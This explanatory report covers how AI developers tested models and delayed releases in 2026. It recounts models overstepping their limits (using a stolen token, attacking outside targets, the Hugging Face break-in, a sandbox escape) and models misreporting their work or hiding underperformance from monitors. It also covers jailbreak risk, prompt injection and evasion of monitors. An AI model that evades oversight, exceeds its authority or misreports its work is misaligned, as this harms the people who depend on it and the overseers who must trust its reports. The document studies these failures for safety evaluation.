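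This arithmetic assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users will do. But attackers try prompts they expect to work, then keep and share the ones that succeed, so a prompt that almost nobody would write by chance can turn up thousands of times a day once somebody posts it on a forum.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test set to forecast the risk of harmful responses after launch. A model that refuses a prompt once may still answer it on the hundredth try, so the researchers estimate the probability that each prompt will draw out harmful content. Most of the danger lies in the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and those probabilities rise in a regular way as the set grows. The researchers transform the ten highest values so that they fall roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of prompts,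 then extend the line to the number expected after launch.

In one study, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is a wide margin for a launch decision, but the method can warn of failures that never occurred in the small test.

Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers don't adapt and that prompts after launch resemble those in the test. They checked their forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. Their method can estimate what happens when many more people send similar prompts, but it can't predict a new kind of attack.

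### Attacks by people and machines

Red-teamers adapt, so their work is the best available imitation of a determined attacker. For Astra, OpenAI told four outside firms which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own red-teamers could also read the model's hidden reasoning and the internal safety policies. One measured part of the automated attacks used about 200,000 hours of computing, equivalent to running one standard AI chip for 23 years.

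Testers who find no weakness in a model's safeguards may have missed one because they had limited time and access. Outside firms found no serious jailbreak in Astra's safeguards, but OpenAI's own searches found some. The outside firms' results alone would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections, which are attacks hidden in web pages or documents. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The security firm Gray Swan used its own collection of 1,810 attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% against Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but an average over single attempts makes the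 risk look smaller than a figure for repeated attempts does.

A bug bounty brings in more people than a company can hire and can continue after launch. Continued testing matters because safeguards can fail after holding up at first, as they did on the sixth day of Anthropic's public challenge. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer also buy jailbreaks on black markets when the price drops to what an amateur criminal might pay. The price would then be a rough measure of how strong the safeguards are. A bounty still misses jailbreaks found by people who would rather use them than sell them.

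### Trials with novices

Whether a jailbreak matters depends on what the attacker can do with the answers. The most direct test is a trial in which one group of novices gets the model and another gets only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Researchers then compare how well the groups do at harmless laboratory work that needs the same skills as making a weapon.

Trials that compare novices working with and without the model are slow, and small ones can miss large effects. Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 50 succeed with it. The model seems to have doubled the success rate, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out that the model made no difference.

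In addition to earlier laboratory studies, OpenAI gave Astra four written tests of laboratory skill and compared its scores with those of scientists. Astra scored 56% on difficult virology questions, where about four in five experts score below 31%. It scored 41% on questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, below the 54% that OpenAI had set as a warning level. After OpenAI adjusted for refusals, Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests.

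OpenAI therefore treated the model as High in biology as a precaution, while accepting that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

### Replaying real use

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave in everyday use, which tests full of hard cases can't measure. Staff take recent conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and replace the older model's last answer with one from the new model. Automated graders then check the new answers for misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI can run the same check on real traffic to see how accurate its forecast was, which few other safety tests allow.

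*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) finds a mixed record so far. It covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about the use of tools. It compares replays with OpenAI's tests using challenging prompts, in cases where both methods applied and the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, while the tests with challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

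But for GPT-5.4, replays did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Many rates barely changed, so that assumption was hard to beat. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to imperfect copies of the conditions in which the model runs, including its tools. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without that problem.

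Replays can't measure anything that happens less often than about once in 200,000 messages, so they are no help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe that might occur once in ten million. They also rely on requests people made to an older model, and users may ask a more capable one for different things.

Companies usually can't share private conversations with outsiders, so OpenAI tried replaying 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection, instead. Forecasts based on these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. That is still accurate enough for an outside group to notice a large change.

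### Astra's alignment results

For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and letting an untested model act on live systems would be dangerous, so another model simulated the tools. A judge shown a replay beside the original picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI also ran tests designed to tempt the models into breaking rules:

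| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in the replay of staff coding tasks | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Attacked a decoy target during very hard hacking exercises | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access error during office work | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |

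A "serious" flag in the replay means that a reasonable user would probably not have expected the action and would strongly object to it. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

The drop from 73 flags to 34 is too large to be explained by chance. If the flags are independent, the true reduction is probably between about 30% and 69%. But 34 flags is still one for every 1,600 tasks, so a million tasks would produce more than 600 serious incidents if no monitor blocked them. Astra also searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. OpenAI's staff may use a coding agent quite differently from the public, so OpenAI treats the replay mainly as evidence about internal use.

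OpenAI judged the replayed tasks from the model's written reasoning, which it found less revealing in Astra than in Sol. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. The flag counts can't distinguish this from a real improvement, which makes tests that check the model's actions directly more valuable.

For its decoy test, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model proves that it has broken into a target by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. It then planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure that was about as hard to take as the flag in one of the easier exercises. A well-behaved model should leave the second flag alone however often it fails at the assigned problem. Sol's 55.4% comes from runs at its maximum reasoning effort; OpenAI had announced 56% two days earlier. Astra solved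 1.3% of the assigned problems legitimately.

OpenAI ran both models without their production safeguards, so Sol's figure reflects the model's own behaviour rather than what customers would have seen. OpenAI had penalised cheating throughout Astra's training but had not trained it on decoys like these, so the result is some evidence that the training generalised. The strength of a zero result depends on the number of runs, and zero cases in 300 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of 1%. The test also covered only two planted services in one type of exercise.

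The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a similar test and got a much worse result. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%. For example, it invented identities to deceive software developers, and made helpful contributions to an open-source project so that its malicious code would be accepted. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs. Other models simulated all the tools, so no real system was at risk. The institute also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research without being told to, and found no cases.

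Astra left OpenAI's decoys alone without being told to, but it attacked outsiders in about one in eight runs of an exercise that looked much the same. A clean result in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another. The institute also found that stating the boundary explicitly cut the attacks about thirtyfold, so developers and customers should take this easy precaution whenever they give an agent a difficult task.

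### Models that recognise tests

Astra often considered whether the institute's exercise was a simulation, and it correctly identified some inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the setting is simulated, the 12% figure is less alarming. But the institute noted that, in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. A model that expects tests may behave well because it thinks someone is grading it, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

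Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had so little time. To its credit, OpenAI included this conclusion in the system card.

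A developer can exclude the runs in which a model mentions a test and check whether the result still holds. In the coding replay, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%. Among tasks where neither did, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the awareness the models expressed doesn't explain the improvement.

More realistic material also makes tests harder for a model to recognise. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all the material from traditional test sets.

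Developers mostly learn about awareness from what the model writes, though, and Astra has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI told both Sol and Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it would underperform by choice. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it did. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is therefore less reassuring for Astra than for Sol.

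### Limited previews and the flattery episode

People using a model for their own work have no reason to make a conversation look like a test. Suppose 1,000 people try a model for two weeks and each hold ten conversations a day. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 75% chance of appearing at least once, but someone also has to notice it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using models to search users' responses for signs of failure. This works best when users object to what the model did.

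In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, and users liked the flattery. The new version also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

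Most of the evidence favoured release. The standard tests generally looked good. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with other users', seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't identified flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used for launch decisions measured flattery, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time.

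OpenAI weighed the numbers against the testers' unease and launched because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly to win users' approval, then treated that approval as evidence that the training had gone well. A model that had learned to flatter people would pass easily. The expert testers were judging something other than users' approval, so their complaint, though vague, deserved more weight than the A/B test.

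Until then, OpenAI had used tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It now promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It added flattery tests to its launch process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. The new rule is a good one, but it's harder to apply than a pass mark, because someone has to delay a popular product on the grounds that it feels wrong.

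### Arguing the whole case

Test results alone don't show that a system is safe. Someone has to explain how they fit together, and in a safety case the developer puts that explanation in writing. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the developer can argue either that the model can't cause a given harm or that, if it can, the safeguards keep the risk low.

Clymer and colleagues wrote an example of the second kind for an imaginary company whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The company pays red-teamers to get the model to answer a set of dangerous requests and records how long they take. It then estimates the annual harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the average chance of success, and the damage from each success. Safeguards lower the chance of success by making each attempt take longer, so more people give up.

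As an invented example, suppose ten novices a year try to make a weapon, and each would have a 10% chance of succeeding after 30 days with an unprotected model. If half of them persist that long, the company should expect 0.5 successes a year. If getting past the safeguards adds 70 days, and only one novice in twenty would keep going for 100 days, expected successes fall to 0.05 a year. The company then subtracts the risk that would exist without its model and compares the result with a limit it set beforehand.

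The argument that the risk stays below the limit depends on these premises:

| Premise | Evidence offered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of capability tests | Skilled attackers or unforeseen routes |
| The test requests resemble what novices would ask | Expert judgement | Nobody has a list of real requests |
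| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones | The two sets are almost identical | Later changes to the product |
| Red-teamers are more skilled than novices and try as hard | Hiring for skill, large rewards, no shares in the company | Thousands of novices may find what a few experts miss |
| The model behaves the same in tests and in use | It has no likely motive to help novices, and models seem unable to fake good behaviour reliably | Newer models recognise tests and hide more |
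| The risk calculation errs on the side of caution | Expert judgement | Very uncertain inputs |
| The company will fix or restrict the model within a month of seeing risk rise | Its own procedures and a simulation | Some attacks take much less than a month |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Its own commitments | The company could change its mind |

The weakest premise is that the risk calculation errs on the side of caution. Clymer and colleagues support it only with expert judgement, and they call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The other evidence about safeguards supports the conclusion only through this calculation. In the invented example, the risk is four times higher if one novice in five would persist for 100 days, rather than one in twenty. Nobody has good data on how long people planning mass murder would persist.

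The one-month deadline may be reasonable for biological weapons, because a novice would need a long time even with a perfect jailbreak. In the example simulation, a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards takes three months to push the risk over the limit. The same deadline would be useless for many cyberattacks. In a supervised test, OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser, and it built a working chain of exploits in 29 hours. The test version of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of case is hard to make when a few answers can do serious damage.

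Safety engineers object more broadly that safety cases for AI alignment borrow the term but depart from long-established practice, in which engineers use the case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). This criticism applies only partly to the misuse example, because its imaginary company keeps testing after launch. The example is useful mainly because critics can see exactly which premise to dispute, which is much harder when a company announces only that its safeguards are sufficient.

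### A checklist for reviewers

Someone reviewing a planned release could ask:

1. **Were the safeguards on or off in each test?** Sol's 55% on the decoy test describes the unprotected model, while the outside firms attacked Astra with its safeguards on.
2. **How many independent runs lie behind each zero?** Three hundred clean runs still allow a failure rate of 1%.
3. **How many attempts does an attacker get?** Gray Swan's 8.5% over 15 attempts is more useful than an average over single ones.
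4. **Who attacked the system, and what could they see?** OpenAI's own searches found jailbreaks when four outside firms had found none that met its criteria.
5. **Is the test still measuring ability?** Astra's perfect ExploitBench score may owe something to memory, and its refusals hid much of its biological knowledge.
6. **How accurate were the developer's last forecasts?** One of OpenAI's replays was wrong by a factor of 21.
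7. **Does the result hold when the model shows no sign of suspecting a test?** The improvement in Astra's coding replay did, but Apollo didn't think its own low rates meant much.
8. **Could the monitor have missed the misbehaviour?** Fewer flags are less reassuring when the model's reasoning has become harder to read.
9. **Did outsiders find something worse?** Astra never touched OpenAI's decoys but attacked outside targets in 12% of the UK institute's runs.
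10. **Are expert testers uneasy about a model that users like?** OpenAI overrode its testers on GPT-4o and had to withdraw the update within days.
11. **Which premise rests only on judgement, and would the decision survive if it were badly wrong?** In the misuse example, changing one guess about patience quadruples the risk.
12. **Can the developer respond faster than the harm can happen?** A month may be enough for a novice with a biology textbook, but Astra needed less than two days to break into a browser.

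## What happened when models were held back in 2026?

Before 2026, a developer that delayed a model for safety had usually finished training it and wanted more time before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also interrupted training and restricted their own employees' use of new models. At the end of September, OpenAI called off a launch planned for October.

### Mythos and misuse

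By February 2026, Anthropic had a model in its Mythos class, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected defenders access to a Mythos-class model in April through Project Glasswing. It released one to the public, Fable 5, on 9 June, at least 14 weeks after it first had a model of that class.

Anthropic was waiting for safeguards against misuse. A week before the launch, it still knew of no developer whose safeguards were strong enough, and its classifiers probably didn't solve the problem in seven days. Instead, Anthropic sent risky requests to a weaker model, so Fable 5 launched without most of the ability that worried the company. This was a good way to shorten the wait for people who wanted Fable 5 for other work. For security researchers outside Glasswing, the wait didn't really end in June. Everyone else lost Fable 5 within days, when the government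 directive that followed the Amazon researchers' bypass took it offline.

Amodei wrote in June that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He thought biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come soon after. Anthropic's precautions for the launch did little to address that last risk, although the company had Mythos-class models in-house for months before releasing one to the public.

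### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on the ExploitGym exercises. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. No malicious user took part, so identity checks and limits on customers would not have helped.

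OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the company already had the protection it needed but wasn't using it in its own evaluation. Tests of dangerous abilities are especially risky because developers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what an attacker could get from it. The test environment may then be the only barrier between the model and the outside world.

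OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of the work on Astra, although Astra had not taken part in the attack. That makes sense, because the weakness was in the environment that OpenAI's models shared. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation and network controls of its training systems, expanded its monitoring, and raised its alignment requirements.

The phrase "two-week pause" understates the delay. After two weeks, OpenAI resumed only smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It kept certain larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, and restarted the large frontier run on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some small experimental runs.

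Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents came to light in late July, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions by itself. This was a different risk from the possible human misuse that had led Anthropic to hold back its Mythos-class models in the spring, and the pause came within two months of their June launch.

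### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI deployed its first model with High cyber ability in February 2026. By early August, it was testing Astra, a model whose cyber ability might be Critical. On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of results and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule this out, and it announced the finding the next day.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so the finding affected OpenAI's own staff immediately. OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights. It extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent and paused whatever didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also promised to recommend security controls to the outside firms that ran its riskier tests, which was sensible given that an evaluation had led to the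 attack on Hugging Face.

Employees also had to wait before they could use Astra freely as a coding agent. The blocking alignment tests and the period of restricted use described in the OpenAI system card amounted to a release gate for OpenAI's own staff. The restricted period also helped the public launch, because OpenAI based its monitoring system for customers on the one it had developed internally.

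On 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview from the public for that reason, so the description fits only if "slowing" means slowing development. Axios also reported that OpenAI intended to release Astra eventually, so the company had largely decided to release the model and was deciding when. Such a delay can still be useful if the release date really depends on the safeguards.

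OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. In a test with 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, Astra found and used two more that nobody had known about. In another test, it combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical ability. By then the stronger refusals, monitoring and limits on advanced cyber access were in place. OpenAI attributed the model's better behavior to changes throughout training, from the composition of the pre-training data to more careful grading during reinforcement learning.

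Two days before the launch, OpenAI announced the Critical designation and its judgement that the safeguards were good enough in the same post. That left outsiders almost no time to dispute the judgement. Several outside organisations had tested the model, but most readers saw their results only in the system card on release day.

Astra was still harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told it to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and took this to suggest that the danger might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

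Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to expand on the limits of its alignment tests. It added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. This qualification would have been more useful on 3 September, when customers were deciding how much to trust the model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had called off the launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

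Reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or scrapped it. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) wrote for AP that OpenAI was delaying the release. But in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. Jain's phrase fits either account because it doesn't specify whether OpenAI would repair GPT-6.1 Astra or replace it. OpenAI's next Astra release was GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

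Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. Jain also described what the company saw as high levels of deception, and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back.

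These two faults are worse together. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room for under £150 a night and to check before paying. The agent finds nothing at that price, pays £180 with a saved card, and reports that the room is within budget. The booking exceeds the agent's authority, and the false report keeps the user from cancelling it in time. An agent that admitted overspending would do much less damage.

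The faults also seem connected to the model's main selling point. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI said it needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful when an agent meets an ordinary error, but an error message may also come from a restriction that somebody set on purpose. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, found a way out of its sandbox to post on GitHub. Training a model to keep trying without also teaching it which obstacles to respect will tend to make it both better at finishing tasks and more likely to bypass restrictions.

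The reported reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was a problem with the model's behavior, not a capability threshold. After the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, and this is the clearest public case of it doing so. OpenAI made the decision before any customer had used the model, whereas it had to withdraw the GPT-4o update after everyone had received it.

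OpenAI published very little of the evidence. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He noted that the company hadn't publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation, and he wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, though he accepted that nobody outside the company could tell how likely this model was to cause harm. The comparison supports withholding the model, but it also shows how little OpenAI disclosed, because a carmaker would have to describe the fault.

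Barez also warned against simply training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem. A model could learn to give honest reports in OpenAI's hotel-booking test, for instance, and still lie about a failed software update. He wanted evidence that improvements would hold beyond the original tests, which is a good standard for GPT-6.2.

### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI kept releasing models in the meantime. On 26 October it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the 6.1 series. OpenAI was still checking for problems of this kind, and the addendum covers whether Terra respects warnings and blocked actions and whether it deceives users.

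OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reproduces the card's safety overview and comments on each point. The overview compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra but doesn't mention the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so readers can't tell from it how much OpenAI improved on the withheld model.

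Most of the changes OpenAI reports address misuse. Tests had shown that the GPT-6.2 models were worse at resisting jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz notes that this only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI also strengthened its protections against distillation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the release included stricter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI said might hinder some vulnerability research and security testing.

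GPT-6.2 Astra had mixed results on the conduct that had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those in which it worked as an agent, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. For example, a coding agent might say that a program is finished without mentioning that it never managed to run the tests.

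OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its actions, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at one aspect of this. The two decisions could be consistent if GPT-6.1 Astra lied outright and often while GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions are rarer or less serious, but OpenAI hasn't published the GPT-6.1 Astra results needed to check. OpenAI evidently accepts some regressions in honesty, and outsiders don't know how large one has to be to stop a launch.

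GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is therefore losing ground if the model only scores similarly to GPT-6 Astra, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the problems harder as models improve. His argument is persuasive about the tests, because the same score is weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if it recognises more of them. But this doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse in real use, and Mowshowitz accepts that monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

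OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, and the model was its first public release with that rating. Since a model at this level speeds up AI research, its most important effects may be inside OpenAI. The company's framework requires protection against theft for such a model. OpenAI went further by increasing its monitoring and checking the model's alignment, but Mowshowitz doubts that these steps would be enough if the stakes were at their highest.

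Customers didn't wait long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra between two and a half and seven weeks after it would have released GPT-6.1 Astra, depending on when in October it had planned that launch.

### Anthropic's November measures

Amodei announced a further set of delays in his essay of 30 November. Several news reports ran them together, but they concern different stages of a model's life:

- **Pre-training.** Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
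- **General release.** It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which pushed back some launches.
- **Internal use.** It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls.

The six-week delay applied to the pre-training run of a model that doesn't exist yet and so can't be released or used. Johnson, however, opened his report by writing that Anthropic was delaying a model's public release and limiting its use by employees, and that this gave researchers six more weeks to work on protections. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, correctly described the delay to training, although the headline referred to a release. Ortutay (2026), writing for AP in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model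 over safety concerns*, described only the delay to training.

The difference matters in working out what Anthropic has given up. The pause in releases affects customers waiting for a finished model, and it has no fixed end and depends on the classifiers. The delay to pre-training probably won't affect customers until much later, when the model from that run arrives late or after less development.

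The reasons differ too. Anthropic delayed pre-training mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no safety or security incident prompted the decision, which Anthropic made "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company paused releases out of concern about misuse, because its classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it wanted for more capable models. For internal use, it was concerned about whether staff could test and control the model well enough.

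Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose nearly half its lead in a six-week delay. Even so, weight security and alignment are hard problems, and Anthropic may well find in January that six weeks wasn't enough time to make sufficient progress on them. Amodei has said he could extend the delay in that case.

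Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves may matter more than the delay itself, because a hundred more people would get much more safety work done in six weeks than the few already doing it, and the earlier transfers have no end date.

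Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help train future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for a significantly more powerful model. Two weeks is enough to find faults that appear every day, but staff may need longer to find faults that appear only in unusual tasks, as OpenAI's experience with its long-running model showed.

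By 3 December, no report had described any further change to the schedule. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's current models remained available. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Rumours of such a discovery at Anthropic had circulated just before Amodei published his essay. Nothing public connects the discoveries to the delays, and Amodei had ruled out an incident as the reason for delaying pre-training.

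### From the user's conduct to the model's

| Case | Trigger | Delay | Remedy | Remaining limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos class | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | At least 14 weeks between the first model and a public one | Early access for defenders; a weaker model answers risky requests | Many harmless requests also went to the weaker model; researchers bypassed the safeguards within days |
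| GPT-6 Astra | The Hugging Face break-in, then possible Critical cyber ability | Two weeks for some training, longer for large runs; release 27 days after the August finding | Isolated systems, tests before internal use, better refusals, monitoring | Reasoning that is harder to monitor; interruptions to legitimate work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse than its predecessor at staying in scope and reporting its actions | October launch called off; GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | A different model, with alignment results mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's | GPT-6.2 Astra omits known obstacles more often and sometimes evades monitors better |
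| Anthropic's next pre-training run | A higher standard for security and alignment, with no incident | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection for the weights; staff moved to safety work | Anthropic alone decides whether it has made enough progress |
| Anthropic's new general releases | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | Until the classifiers improve | Better classifiers | Existing models remain available |
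| One Anthropic model in internal use | A need for more tests and stronger controls | Limited use during that work | Stronger monitoring and controls | The staff who can use the model are still exposed to its mistakes |

In the spring, Anthropic worried mainly about what people would do with Mythos. In August, OpenAI prepared for both malicious users and unauthorised actions by Astra, and in September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own conduct. The concerns changed because developers were building agents. An agent with access to a company's servers can do serious damage and then give a false account of it, which is much worse than a chatbot exaggerating what it has done.

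Developers still delay releases over misuse. Anthropic paused its releases in November because of its misuse classifiers, and OpenAI had to repair GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaks before launch. Developers now have a second reason to hold a model back, and a model can pass one kind of test while failing the other. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra might have refused every request for a cyberattack and still been unfit for release.

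### Gates on internal use and training

A developer that worries about the model's own conduct needs safeguards in place before launch. Anthropic has said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence of this, because the victim was an outside company and the agents were in a test that no customer could access.

Even a small rate of misbehaviour adds up during internal use. If a company's employees gave Astra 10,000 tasks a day for ten weeks before launch, it would take more than 400 seriously objectionable actions at the rate found in OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks. Most would probably do little harm, but a coding agent inside an AI company may be able to reach passwords, unreleased models and the systems that monitor it.

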